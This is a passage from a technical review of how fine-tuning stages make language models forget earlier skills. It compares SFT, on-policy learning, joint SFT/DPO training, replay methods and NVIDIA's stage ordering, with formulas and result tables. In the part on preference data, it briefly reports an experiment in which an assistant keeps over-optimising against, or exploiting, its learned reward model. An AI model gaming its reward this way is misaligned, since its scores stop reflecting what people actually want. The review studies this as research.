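| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.8 | 28.5 / 2.1 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 | 7.3 | 18.5 |

SFT and SDFT perform similarly on chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, SFT could learn well only by forgetting a good deal. When forgetting was limited to 3 points, SFT lost about two thirds of its gain on the exam, while SDFT kept most of its gain. This is the study's clearest sign that an on-policy method can do something that tuning SFT cannot, at least within the settings tried.

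SDFT also worked over a wider range of learning rates, though it too could forget severely at high rates. For chemistry, choosing settings by new-task score alone raised SFT's score on the new task by another 2.2 points but lowered its score on older skills by 7.1. For SDFT, the gain was about 1.3 points and the loss was 3.2.

Training with SDFT took about 1.9 times as much computation as SFT, but SFT needs a more careful search. Testing only four SFT combinations per task found the best one for chemistry and tool use, and came within 2.7 points of the best sum on the bar exam. But such a search protects only the skills that developers test and those that improve or decline with them.

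Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign of forgetting that doesn't require testing old skills. Neither the size of the weight changes nor the loss on the new task distinguished runs that forgot badly from those that did not. They did not track KL divergence on the new task, which *RL's Razor* proposes for this purpose.

### How the learning rate affects forgetting

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) tested the effect of the learning rate more directly. They fine-tuned four models with 1 billion weights on assistant conversations, using a range of rates. Every model lost some general ability, and when compared at the same training loss, those trained at higher rates lost more.

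Doubling the size of a step roughly doubles the drift, or how far the model's internal representations rotate away from the original ones, but less than doubles the improvement on the new data. Smaller steps can therefore achieve the same improvement with less drift. Suppose a large step lowers the new loss by 6 units and causes 10 units of drift, while a step half the size lowers it by 4 and causes 5. Lowering the loss by 12 then takes two large steps with 20 units of drift, or three small ones with 15.

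The starting model also affects forgetting. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which tends to leave the model in a region where the loss rises more steeply as the weights change. Rofin and colleagues found that checkpoints from this stage forgot more when fine-tuned, though they describe the evidence that the steeper loss is the cause as correlational. They measured fit to the training data, not performance on new examples of the task, so their results do not show how low a learning rate developers can use before learning suffers.

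This account is compatible with *RL's Razor*. On-policy data and small steps may both reduce forgetting by leading the model to a solution close to where it started. Measuring the KL divergence between well-tuned SFT models and their starting models would test this directly, but none of these papers reports that measurement.

### The algorithm or the comparison?

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a fair comparison. SFT can appear to cause severe forgetting when its settings are chosen only for the new task, but it can cause very little at gentler settings. The large losses that Tang, Hua and colleagues measured after SFT therefore don't establish how much forgetting is unavoidable with SFT.

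Unfair tuning does not fully explain the conflict. *RL's Razor* compared the best results from a broad sweep that included the learning rate and batch size Joshi and colleagues later chose for chemistry. It still found a steep trade-off between new-task accuracy and old skills on that task, in models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Joshi and colleagues found almost no trade-off at 7 billion until they pursued the last two points of accuracy. Part of the conflict may therefore be about how much new-task accuracy to require. The two studies also used different training answers and different tests of old skills, and no one has yet reconciled their results.

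Both titles suggest more than the evidence supports. Training a model on its own recent answers makes it easier to learn without forgetting, across more settings and probably on harder tasks. But it isn't necessary, because SFT with small steps often does nearly as well.

It is uncertain how far this applies to repeated rounds, since most of the experiments train one starting model on one new task. Joshi and colleagues did train one model on chemistry, then tool use, then the bar exam without severe forgetting, and *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting* also used a sequence of tasks. But both sequences consist of different tasks, whereas Meta trained the same general assistant in every round. Even if each round ends close to the model it started from, the model can be far from the first one after several rounds, as in the earlier example with a replaced reference.

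These reinforcement learning experiments also mostly used tasks with a right answer, where a correct answer cannot score any higher. A reward model can score some acceptable answers above others, so selecting by score can weaken a quality that the scores undervalue. Meta's rejection sampling was close to on-policy if each version continued from the last one's weights, yet V3 was worse at rhyming than earlier versions.

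## Is it better to train supervised and preference objectives in sequence or together?

Most pipelines run SFT first and a preference or reward stage afterwards, so the second stage can undo part of what the model learned in the first. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should train on both objectives together. They prove that training on one and then the other can leave a model short of the best trade-off between them, however long it trains. In a careful 2026 comparison on mathematics, training in sequence nevertheless worked better. The two results are compatible because the model was learning different styles of answer from the two objectives in the first case, but learning to solve the same problems from both in the second.

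### The two losses

For N examples, each with a prompt x and a target answer y, the SFT loss is:

L_SFT(θ) = −(1/N) Σ ln π_θ(y | x)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and π_θ(y | x) for the probability that the model answers x with y. A target answer with a probability of 50 per cent adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with 90 per cent adds 0.11.

For M pairs, each with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the DPO loss is:

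L_DPO(θ) = −(1/M) Σ ln σ(β · [r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]), where r(y) = ln(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference into a probability, and π_ref is the fixed reference model. With a larger β, the model can satisfy the preferences while staying closer to the reference. The loss depends only on the difference between the two r terms, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

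Fernando and colleagues combine the losses with a weight λ between 0 and 1, where a higher λ puts more emphasis on preferences:

L_λ(θ) = λ · L_DPO(θ) + (1 − λ) · L_SFT(θ)

The optimality gap is L_λ(θ) minus the lowest value L_λ can take for any model weights θ. When the gap is zero, no change to the weights can improve one loss without worsening the other.

### How the second stage overshoots

The theorem states that there are datasets for which sequential training leaves a gap that never closes, even when both stages run for a very long time. One such case is enough to prove it, so Fernando and colleagues built a model with a single weight, one preference pair and one SFT example. The DPO loss falls as θ decreases, and the SFT loss falls as θ increases. With equal emphasis on both (λ = 0.5), the losses in the proof take these values:

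| θ | DPO loss | SFT loss | Combined loss | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −10 | 0.69 | 5.01 | 2.85 | 0.27 |
| −5 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 0 |
| 0 | 5.01 | 0.69 | 2.85 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 7.50 | 0.08 | 3.79 | 1.21 |

The best compromise between the two objectives is θ = −5. Training starts at θ = 0, and a long DPO stage pushes θ below −10. Each SFT step is at least as large as the matching DPO step, so an SFT stage with the same number of steps then undoes the whole DPO stage and returns θ to 0 or above.

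θ passes −5 as it rises, though, so a developer who stopped the SFT stage there would have reached the compromise by training in sequence. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes that both stages run for the same large number of steps. In practice, developers choose each stage's length and learning rate, and the previous section showed how much those choices can change forgetting.

The theorem also doesn't show how often real datasets conflict like this. Fernando and colleagues matched similar prompts from their two training datasets and compared the answers. For some pairs, the preferred answer and the SFT target had almost nothing in common, which might indicate a conflict. But the prompts were mostly similar in sentence structure rather than meaning, and the researchers describe this evidence as less conclusive than their constructed example.

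The proofs assume a simplified model in which each possible answer has a fixed list of features of limited size. The model scores an answer by taking a weighted sum of its features, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Both losses are then convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global minimum.

This describes a language model only when developers train the final output layer alone. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the features, as does LoRA, which Fernando and colleagues used in their experiments. The loss surface can then have many local minima, and the order of training may determine which one the model reaches. A network with billions of weights may also be able to fit both datasets without compromise. The proof shows one way sequential training can fail, but experiments are needed to establish whether it fails this way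 in practice.

### ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT

The obvious alternative to training in sequence is to minimise a weighted sum of both losses at every step, which Fernando and colleagues call Mix. This takes more memory and time, so they propose two methods that alternate between the objectives throughout training, updating the model on one at a time.

At each step, ALRIGHT picks DPO with probability λ and SFT otherwise, draws examples from the corresponding dataset and adjusts the weights using that loss alone. On average, these steps follow the gradient of the combined loss. For convex losses, the expected gap between the combined loss and its minimum after T steps is provably at most a constant times (ln T)/√T. Going from 10,000 steps to a million cuts that limit by about 85 per cent.

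MAXRIGHT trains on whichever objective has the larger weighted gap between its current loss and the lowest loss it could reach. It computes both losses on sampled examples, subtracts the lowest value each could reach, and multiplies the DPO gap by λ and the SFT gap by 1 − λ. Suppose the DPO loss is 0.6 and could reach 0.4, while the SFT loss is 1.5 and could reach 1.0. With λ at 0.5, the weighted gaps are 0.10 for DPO and 0.25 for SFT, so MAXRIGHT takes an SFT step. With λ at 0.75, they are 0.15 and 0.125, so it takes a DPO step.

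The lowest reachable losses are unknown, so the researchers estimated them by training a separate model on each objective. To save time, they compared the two losses only every tenth step. Between comparisons, MAXRIGHT updates the shortfall for the objective it is training on and reuses the last known value for the other. Comparing at every step kept the model closer to the intended trade-off but was slow, and comparing every thousandth step made the model swing back and forth between the objectives.

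### Results and cost

Fernando and colleagues trained Pythia-1B and Llama 3 8B with LoRA, using instructions with GPT-4 answers for SFT and human preferences between assistant replies for DPO. When Pythia was trained with DPO first, sequential training favoured the SFT objective even after five passes of DPO and one of SFT. When SFT came first, the sequential model did better on the DPO loss and worse on the SFT loss. MAXRIGHT came closest to the lowest values of both losses in the DPO-first comparison.

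For Llama 3 8B, the sequential version ran SFT and then DPO. The researchers measured MMLU accuracy and win rate, which is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to the dataset's human-preferred answer. All figures are percentages, and the three values in each cell are for λ of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Sequential training has no λ, so its three runs divide four passes between SFT and DPO as 3 and 1, 2 and 2, and 1 and 3.

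| Method | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sequential | 73.2 / 72.8 / 72.7 | 57.2 / 65.6 / 59.4 |
| Mix | 73.5 / 73.4 / 72.3 | 81.9 / 84.2 / 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7 / 72.7 / 75.5 | 88.3 / 85.8 / 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 / 73.4 / 74.2 | 86.6 / 86.1 / 83.8 |

ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT did not consistently beat sequential training on MMLU, although the paper's text says they did. ALRIGHT scored slightly lower than sequential training at λ = 0.5, as did MAXRIGHT at λ = 0.25. Most of the MMLU differences are small, and the table gives no error ranges.

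The difference in win rate is much larger, between 19 and 31 points. This is surprising because the sequential model trained on preferences last and should have done well on them, but the sample answers suggest an explanation. When asked what goes in a tackle box, the sequential model began "Lures for fish. And stuff.", while the other models gave full lists of equipment. DPO on short, casual dialogue had probably weakened the detailed style that SFT taught, and a GPT-4 judge tends to score detailed answers higher. If so, the sequential model's lower win rate reflects forgetting of style rather than knowledge.

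The comparison was slightly uneven. The joint methods had a stopping rule based on a good trade-off found in earlier runs, while the sequential runs continued to the end. A sequential run with a well-chosen stopping point might have lost less.

The two alternating methods, ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT, performed about as well as Mix and were faster. Mix took up to 53 per cent longer than sequential training on Pythia and up to 58 per cent longer on Llama, whereas they added little time and sometimes reduced it. MAXRIGHT also requires the two runs that estimate the lowest losses, although developers can reuse those estimates for other values of λ.

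A simpler compromise keeps the two stages but includes some SFT in the second. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025), which trains small models on the written reasoning of larger ones, adds a weighted SFT loss to the DPO loss because without it the model forgot part of its SFT training and produced long outputs that were reasoning in form only.

### Blending demonstrations with reinforcement learning

Many researchers have tried to combine SFT with reinforcement learning in the same way. They hope demonstrations can show the model how to solve problems it never answers correctly, since reinforcement learning gets no useful signal from those problems.

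Adding the two losses is not enough. In a preliminary test on school mathematics problems, *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) compared a fixed, equal sum of the losses with reinforcement learning alone and with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The fixed sum earned the lowest reward of the three. Later methods therefore adjust the blend during training:

- LUFFY adds expert solutions to the group of the model's own answers that GRPO compares.
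- ReLIFT alternates reinforcement learning with SFT on problems the model cannot solve.
- Prefix-RFT gives the model the start of an expert solution and lets it write the rest.
- *SRFT* (2025) uses both losses in every batch and weights them according to how spread out the model's token probabilities are.
- HPT, from *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), uses SFT when all of the model's attempts at a problem fail and GRPO otherwise.

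All five reported better results than SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that most of those comparisons had used an SFT baseline weakened by software bugs. One bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training on many GPUs, which splits large batches into smaller pieces and should add up their gradients. When it kept the optimiser's data in ordinary memory to save GPU memory, it passed on only the gradient from the first piece. The other bug was in OpenRLHF, a training framework, which averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged those averages, giving tokens in short pieces too much weight.

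Fixing both bugs raised the SFT model's average on six tests from 48.3 to 54.0, and the DeepSpeed fix accounted for most of the gain. *SRFT* had a different problem, a learning rate ten times lower than the other papers used. Limozin and colleagues raised it and changed related settings, which added 5.5 points. They could not fully confirm how ReLIFT and HPT had trained their SFT baselines.

They then compared the corrected pipeline with the five methods on the same 46,000 mathematics problems. The other tests in the table cover science and general knowledge. They reran ReLIFT to get its Qwen scores because the ReLIFT paper does not include results for every mathematics test.

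| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other tests | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT only | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |

Training in sequence scored higher on mathematics, by 3.8 points for Qwen and 22.2 for Llama. The Llama comparison is less well controlled, because three of the published scores come from papers that used a different prompt format. Still, the training curves may explain the large gap. When Llama started reinforcement learning after SFT, it earned about 60 per cent of the available reward. LUFFY and ReLIFT, which had no separate SFT stage, never passed 30 per cent in 500 steps.

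Extra training does not explain the sequential model's lead either. With only 50 steps of reinforcement learning, the sequential Qwen model still averaged 55.6 on mathematics, higher than every blended method. That run used about 55 per cent of LUFFY's computation and 41 per cent of ReLIFT's.

SRFT did best on the other tests, which are the study's closest measure of older skills. The study covers only mathematics training in two models. Limozin and colleagues did not try a blended stage after a properly trained SFT stage, though they acknowledge it might help.

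These results don't refute Fernando and colleagues, since correct demonstrations and a reward for correct answers both push a model towards solving the problem. The second stage has little reason to undo the first. It also trains on the model's own answers, which the previous section linked to less forgetting, while Fernando and colleagues ran DPO on a fixed set of other people's and models' replies. Joint training seems most useful when the objectives pull in different directions and the developer wants to keep both. (Successive DPO stages on different preferences, the subject of *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), come up in a later section on safety, and the order of reinforcement-learning domains in one on current pipelines.)

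### What a separate first stage makes possible

Preference data are most useful when they compare answers the current model would give. A pretrained model gives few answers worth comparing, so developers need some SFT before they can collect such data. They could instead run long DPO training on answers from other sources, but *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* describes a "squeezing effect" in which this makes even the preferred answers less probable. The DPO loss can still improve when this happens, for example if the preferred answer's probability falls from 10 to 5 per cent while the rejected answer's falls from 10 to 1 per cent.

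Joint training could also sample new response pairs from the model as it changes, but someone would have to judge them continually. Fernando and colleagues did not test this. Their joint methods still needed an SFT run first to produce the reference model for DPO.

Separate stages are also easier to debug. Limozin and colleagues found the two bugs by checking an SFT model against one trained with independent code. If they had only had a score from a combined run, it would have been harder to tell whether the supervised or the preference part was at fault.

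But tuning each stage for its own score can lead developers to pick the wrong checkpoint. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites evidence that checkpoints with higher SFT accuracy can end up weaker after identical reinforcement learning. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on general conversations and then applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different points in that training. More SFT led to worse final results. The model with no SFT did best, and just 20 steps, or about 10,000 examples, caused a substantial decline. SFT did help a great deal in the experiments by Limozin and colleagues, probably because the demonstrations were worked solutions to the same kind of problem. A developer therefore has to judge an SFT checkpoint by how well it performs after the next stage, which makes tuning stages one by one less convenient.

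*Decouple before Integration* (2026) trains one copy of a model with SFT and another with reinforcement learning, then combines their weight changes when the model is used. This prevents either stage from overwriting the other during training, though the two sets of changes may still interfere once combined.

A later stage can also repair damage from an earlier one. After SFT on mathematics, the Qwen model in the 2026 comparison scored 24.6 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, about the score expected from guessing. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone then raised its score to 40.6 per cent. Some of the gain may come from shorter answers, since the average length fell from about 5,000 to 3,700 tokens and the test cut answers off at 8,192. The paper gives no score for the model before SFT, so it is unclear how much of the gain was recovery of lost skill.

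*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could not restore ability lost during SFT if SFT had gone on too long. Performance on problems unlike the training data peaked early in SFT, then declined even as scores on the training task kept rising. In *GRRR* (2026), the weight changes from reinforcement learning were much smaller than those from the preceding SFT and, by the paper's measure, nearly at right angles to them, so reinforcement learning in those models did not simply reverse what SFT had done.

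SFT works worse after reinforcement learning than before it. *SRFT* reports lower scores on every benchmark with SFT second. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) attributes this to the larger weight changes that SFT makes, which can overwrite the smaller ones from reinforcement learning. The paper adds that the effect might reverse if reinforcement learning made the larger changes.

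## Does replaying data from earlier rounds prevent the loss?

Developers can protect an earlier skill by replaying old data in later rounds, so that training penalizes the model for doing worse on the old examples. In experiments, replay often removes most of the measured forgetting, with little harm to new learning. But it protects only what the replayed data cover, and a skill can keep declining if training still rewards behavior that weakens it.

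Developers can replay several kinds of material:

| Material | How it enters later training | What it can preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The model also trains to predict this text | General knowledge and language ability |
| Earlier SFT answers | They join the new SFT data, or add an SFT loss to reinforcement learning | Skills and formats that the answers demonstrate |
| Top-scoring answers from all earlier rounds | They join the candidates or the training set for rejection sampling fine-tuning | Skills that older versions had and the reward model scores highly |
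| Old preference pairs | They help train the next reward model, or go into DPO | Qualities that people preferred in earlier rounds |
| Text the model generates itself | A frozen copy writes it, and the model trains to keep its predictions on it | Whatever the copy can still do and happens to write |

Meta's repair of Llama 2-Chat used top-scoring answers from earlier rounds. Most of the measurements come from other kinds of replay.

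### Early uses in RLHF

OpenAI replayed pretraining text in InstructGPT because RLHF had lowered the model's scores on several public language tests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives the objective for this method, PPO-ptx:

objective = E[r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y | x)/π_SFT(y | x))] + γ · E[ln π(z)]

Each E is an average. The first is the average reward, minus the usual KL penalty, over the answers y that the model π gives to prompts x. The second is an average over passages z of pretraining text, and it rises as the model predicts them better. The weight γ controls how much the replayed text counts, and γ = 0 gives ordinary PPO.

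OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every answer in reinforcement learning, or about 2 million pretraining examples in all. For each small batch, it calculated one gradient for the reward and another for the pretraining text, multiplied the pretraining gradient by a coefficient γ of 27.8, and added the two.

PPO-ptx reduced the losses on every test. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, the model scored higher than GPT-3, the pretrained model it started from. It still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on two reading comprehension tests, DROP and SQuADv2. People's preferences between answers changed little. Strengthening the KL penalty instead reduced reward much more than PPO-ptx did and never fully restored the reading scores, probably because the penalty applied only to answers to the RLHF prompts.

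Peng, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, replayed answers that the model had written before RLHF. They grouped the training prompts by meaning, which should keep a common kind of request from crowding out the rest, and took the highest-scoring answers in each group. They then added an SFT loss on these answers to PPO, with a weight of 0.01.

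To measure forgetting, they used GPT-4 to compare the trained models with the SFT model on 1,704 examples from the SFT test data. The figures are percentages:

| Training | Better than SFT | Worse than SFT | Tie |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO with an ordinary reward model | 16.9 | 29.3 | 53.8 |
| PPO with an advantage model | 9.7 | 8.4 | 81.9 |
| PPO with an advantage model and rehearsal | 10.3 | 8.0 | 81.8 |

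The advantage model scores an answer relative to the current model's expected reward on the same prompt, which keeps scores for different tasks on a similar scale. The advantage model accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Rehearsal added about ten wins and removed about eight losses, which is too few to show much. Peng and colleagues report no run that combined rehearsal with the ordinary reward model, where there was more forgetting to prevent.

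### How much old text is enough?

Much smaller amounts of replay can work in ordinary fine-tuning. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights. They then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, such as emails and mathematics problems, with 0.3 to 30 million tokens of new data. Pretraining text made up between zero and 5 per cent of the mix. They measured forgetting by the rise in next-token loss on pretraining text, and fitted this formula:

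loss after = loss before + A · D^b / ((1 + B · p) · N)^a + E

D is the number of new tokens available, N is the number of weights in the model, and p is the share of pretraining text in the mix. The researchers fitted the formula's constants separately for each kind of text. According to the formula, forgetting increases with the amount of new data and decreases with model size. Replay has the same effect as multiplying the number of weights by 1 + B · p.

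Replaying 1 per cent divides the middle term by about 28 for mathematics problems, where B is 9,135 and a is 0.74, but only halves it for Wikipedia, where B is 287 and a is 0.53. Replay does not reduce E, a rise of 0.05 to 0.06. Bethune and colleagues say that 1 per cent prevents forgetting, but under their formula some of the rise remains. They attribute E to the learning rate, which was higher in fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining and so undid some of the benefit of that final phase.

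Replaying more text had little effect on the best loss the models reached on the new text, although they took more steps to reach it. When new data were scarce, a little replay sometimes improved the result by reducing overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on others.

In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) found larger benefits from replay for the new task. They pretrained models with 150 million weights on web text, then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens from one new domain, with or without more web text. They kept the total number of training steps the same. Without replay, a model would have needed 1.87 times as much new data to do equally well on instruction following, 1.49 times as much on mathematics and 1.09 times as much on code.

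They also tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, whose pretraining data are not public, by replaying similar data from other sources. General instruction data improved accuracy on a web-navigation task by up to 4.5 per cent, more than demonstrations from a different web-navigation dataset did. General web text improved accuracy on questions in Basque by up to 2 per cent.

Kotha and Liang suggest two reasons why replay helps. It slightly reduces an instability in the first steps of fine-tuning, and it may limit overfitting to a small dataset. Replay helped most when pretraining had included little data from the new domain. When they moved three quarters of the new data into pretraining, replay no longer helped and sometimes did harm.

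Replay also adds training steps if the amount of new data stays the same. A replay share of ρ multiplies the number of steps by 1/(1 − ρ), so a share of 1 per cent adds about 1 per cent more steps, and a share of 50 per cent doubles the total.

Kotha and Liang measured only performance on the new task. They found that replay can leave it unharmed or even improve it, but they didn't test whether replay preserved older skills. Neither study used a reward in training, and nobody has shown that 1 per cent replay would be enough in RLHF. OpenAI used far more replay in InstructGPT, and some losses remained.

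### Text the model generates itself

Developers who lack the original data can have the model write its own replay text before new training begins. Marek and colleagues first tested this on a model with 2 million weights, which learned, in order, to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, accuracy on each old task collapsed as the model learned the next. The researchers then froze a copy of the model before each new task, had it write examples of the earlier tasks, and mixed these into training, which eliminated the forgetting.

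Their training objective is:

total loss = loss on new data + λ · loss on replay data

The replay loss can be the usual next-token loss or the KL divergence from the frozen copy. Suppose the copy gives "moon" a probability of 60 per cent as the next word and "sun" 40 per cent, and then generates "moon". The next-token loss depends only on the probability the model gives "moon", while the KL divergence compares the model's probabilities with the full 60–40 split. When the copy generated the text, the two losses change the model in the same direction on average, but the next-token loss is noisier.

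The choice between a KL penalty and the next-token loss matters more when the model didn't write the replayed text itself. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, then tested its science and general knowledge. They replayed either text the model had written or pretraining data from OLMo 3, a different model. Both kinds of text almost eliminated forgetting when used with a KL penalty, but replaying the OLMo text with the next-token loss caused more forgetting than no replay. This is probably because the next-token loss taught the model to imitate unfamiliar text, while the KL penalty only discouraged changes to its predictions.

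Kotha and Liang replayed substitute data with the next-token loss and improved performance on the new task, but they did not check what other skills the model had lost. The Verilog result suggests that developers should check for this.

Replay can also shorten training. In experiments on models with 6 million weights, replay prevented the severe forgetting that a high learning rate otherwise causes, so the models could train at that rate and reach their target sooner.

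In the Verilog experiment, the researchers generated replay text by giving the assistant only the marker that begins a text. It produced passages resembling its pretraining data, including an article about Cinderella and some Python code. Replaying this text may preserve knowledge from pretraining but miss what the assistant learned in post-training. Since assistants learn to answer requests rather than write them, the text could contain poems but no example of a user asking for one.

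### When the reward still disfavours rhyme

Replaying old answers does not change which answers earn a higher reward. In the earlier invented example, each round of selection halved the odds that a poem rhymed, so the share of rhymed poems fell from 80 per cent to 67, then 50, then 33.

Suppose that in the third round the developers draw candidates equally from the original model and the two later versions, instead of only from the newest. These models rhyme 80, 67 and 50 per cent of the time, so about 66 per cent of the pooled poems rhyme, giving odds of 1.9 to 1. Selection halves the odds to 0.95 to 1, and the new model rhymes on 49 per cent of poem prompts, compared with 33 per cent without the pool. If the developers keep adding each new version to the pool, the shares continue as follows:

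| Round | Newest model's answers only | Equal pool of all versions |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 33% | 49% |
| 4 | 20% | 44% |
| 5 | 11% | 41% |

The old versions slow the decline by raising the pool's average, but each new version still rhymes less often than the pool it came from.

The decline stops if some old answers bypass selection. Suppose half the poems in every training set are unselected answers from the original model, 80 per cent of which rhyme, and the other half are selected from the newest model's answers. If training resumes from the version that rhymes half the time, the share of poems that rhyme rises to 57 per cent in the next round and eventually settles at about 63 per cent. But the unselected half of the training set also lacks any real improvements that come from selecting for reward.

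### Old preference pairs

Another approach is to correct the reward. If people chose rhymed poems in earlier rounds, keeping those choices in the reward model's training data may help it keep giving rhymed poems higher scores. This would not help if people had never cared much about rhyme, or had rarely compared rhymed poems with unrhymed ones.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared ways of using old preference data over four rounds. A reward model with 7 billion weights stood in for human judges, and its score served as the true reward. In each round it judged pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these judgements, then used PPO to train an assistant with 410 million weights.

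One version of the small reward model trained only on the latest pairs, another on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, and a third on every pair collected so far. In this comparison, the assistant restarted from the SFT model each round. Using every pair gave the highest true reward from the second round onwards. Sampling did only slightly better than using the latest pairs alone.

These results suggest that most of the benefit came from having more data. By the fourth round, the reward model with all the pairs had 4,000, while the others had 1,000. The sampled set also contained old pairs, but mixing them in without enlarging the dataset achieved little. Wolf and colleagues also link their result to earlier evidence that larger datasets reduce over-optimisation. Keeping all the pairs means that the compute needed to train the reward model in each round grows in proportion to the number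 of rounds so far. Over four rounds, it processes 10,000 pairs instead of 4,000.

They also tried keeping old reward models instead of the data. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or weights of all the models did not clearly beat using the newest one. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores did almost as well as keeping all the pairs.

Replaying old preferences did not correct an assistant that had already learned to exploit the reward model. When the researchers used sampled preference pairs but continued training from the previous round's assistant, it over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover. Assistants that restarted from the SFT model, with the same kind of sampling, improved every round. The experiment measured only average reward, so it does not show whether any particular skill survived. The simulated judge may also be more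 consistent than people are.

### Stale answers and missing prompts

Training on answers from an earlier version of the model can preserve a skill, but it can also bring back faults that later training had corrected. An early version's poems might rhyme well but ignore the requested subject, and a model trained on them may learn to do both. Removing poems that the current reward model scores low helps with the off-topic ones, but it also reintroduces any bias that reward model has against rhyme. A developer could instead have an earlier checkpoint score the new model's own answers, a method the next section covers.

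Old answers also become less typical of the current model. Peng and colleagues allow for this when they estimate a prompt's average reward from answers by several versions of the model. They weight each old answer by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it, so an answer with probabilities of 1 and 4 per cent gets a weight of a quarter. This corrects the estimate for the current model, but it gives little weight to any kind of answer the model has nearly stopped producing.

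With self-generated replay, the model trains on the outputs of a frozen copy of itself, including the effects of that copy's errors and earlier losses. If the copy rhymes on 67 per cent of poem prompts, down from an original 80 per cent, even perfect replay only keeps the share at 67 per cent.

Storage is a smaller problem. In one run by Bethune and colleagues, a 1 per cent share of pretraining text came to only about 600,000 tokens by the time the model reached its best result on the new data. They then limited the supply to between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens. Even a very small supply was enough when fine-tuning was short, but in longer runs the model saw the same passages many times and began to overfit them. Forgetting then increased, so long runs need more varied text. (A later section discusses mixing in safety data.)

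A random sample of old data can easily miss a rare skill. If one old prompt in 10,000 asks for a villanelle, a strict 19-line verse form, a sample of 5,000 prompts has about a 61 per cent chance of containing none. Grouping prompts by meaning, as in selective rehearsal, can give poetry its own share of the sample, but villanelles may still end up in a broad group of creative requests.

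## How do current pipelines recover skills lost between stages?

Besides replaying old data, developers can reuse saved earlier checkpoints, either by having them score the new model's answers or by averaging their weights with the new model's. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that uses earlier checkpoints as scorers and orders its stages so that later ones can repair damage from earlier ones. The model, which NVIDIA released in March 2026, has 30 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them for each token.

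### Choosing the order of stages

After SFT, the model goes through seven stages:

| Stage | What it trains | Steps |
|---|---|---:|
| 1. Instruction following | Meeting conditions a program can check, such as a word limit | about 180 |
| 2. Multi-domain reinforcement learning | Multiple-choice science questions, tool use and structured output | about 70 |
| 3. Multi-domain on-policy distillation | Restoring the balance between skills | 40–50 |
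| 4. RLHF | Human preferences | about 30 |
| 5. Long-context reinforcement learning | Questions about very long texts | about 30 |
| 6. Code reinforcement learning | Competitive programming problems | – |
| 7. Software engineering reinforcement learning | Repairing code in existing projects | – |

Instruction following comes first because training on it can lower scores on ArenaHard, a test in which another model judges the answers as a stand-in for human preference. RLHF later restores those scores and, according to Yang and colleagues, has a negligible effect on instruction following. If RLHF came first, instruction training would undo some of its gains. An early instruction stage also produces a checkpoint that can serve as a teacher in stage 3.

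This order works only if RLHF leaves instruction following intact, which depended on how the developers ran it. When they applied RLHF to answers both with and without written reasoning, instruction following fell so far that they could not fully recover it, so they applied it only to answers with reasoning. They also used a KL penalty in RLHF to protect other skills, but not in the instruction, multi-domain and long-context stages.

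Yang and colleagues do not think one order of stages suits every model. They changed the order they had used for their previous model because better SFT data and harder tasks had altered how the model behaved. They report no run with the same stages in a different order, so the evidence for the new order is mostly their own observation during development.

They also decided case by case whether to train domains together. They combined three domains in stage 2 because the mixture lowered no benchmark score and answers in all three took similar amounts of time to generate and check. In the long-context stage, adding other domains hurt unrelated benchmarks, so they trained on long texts alone.

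### Using earlier checkpoints as teachers

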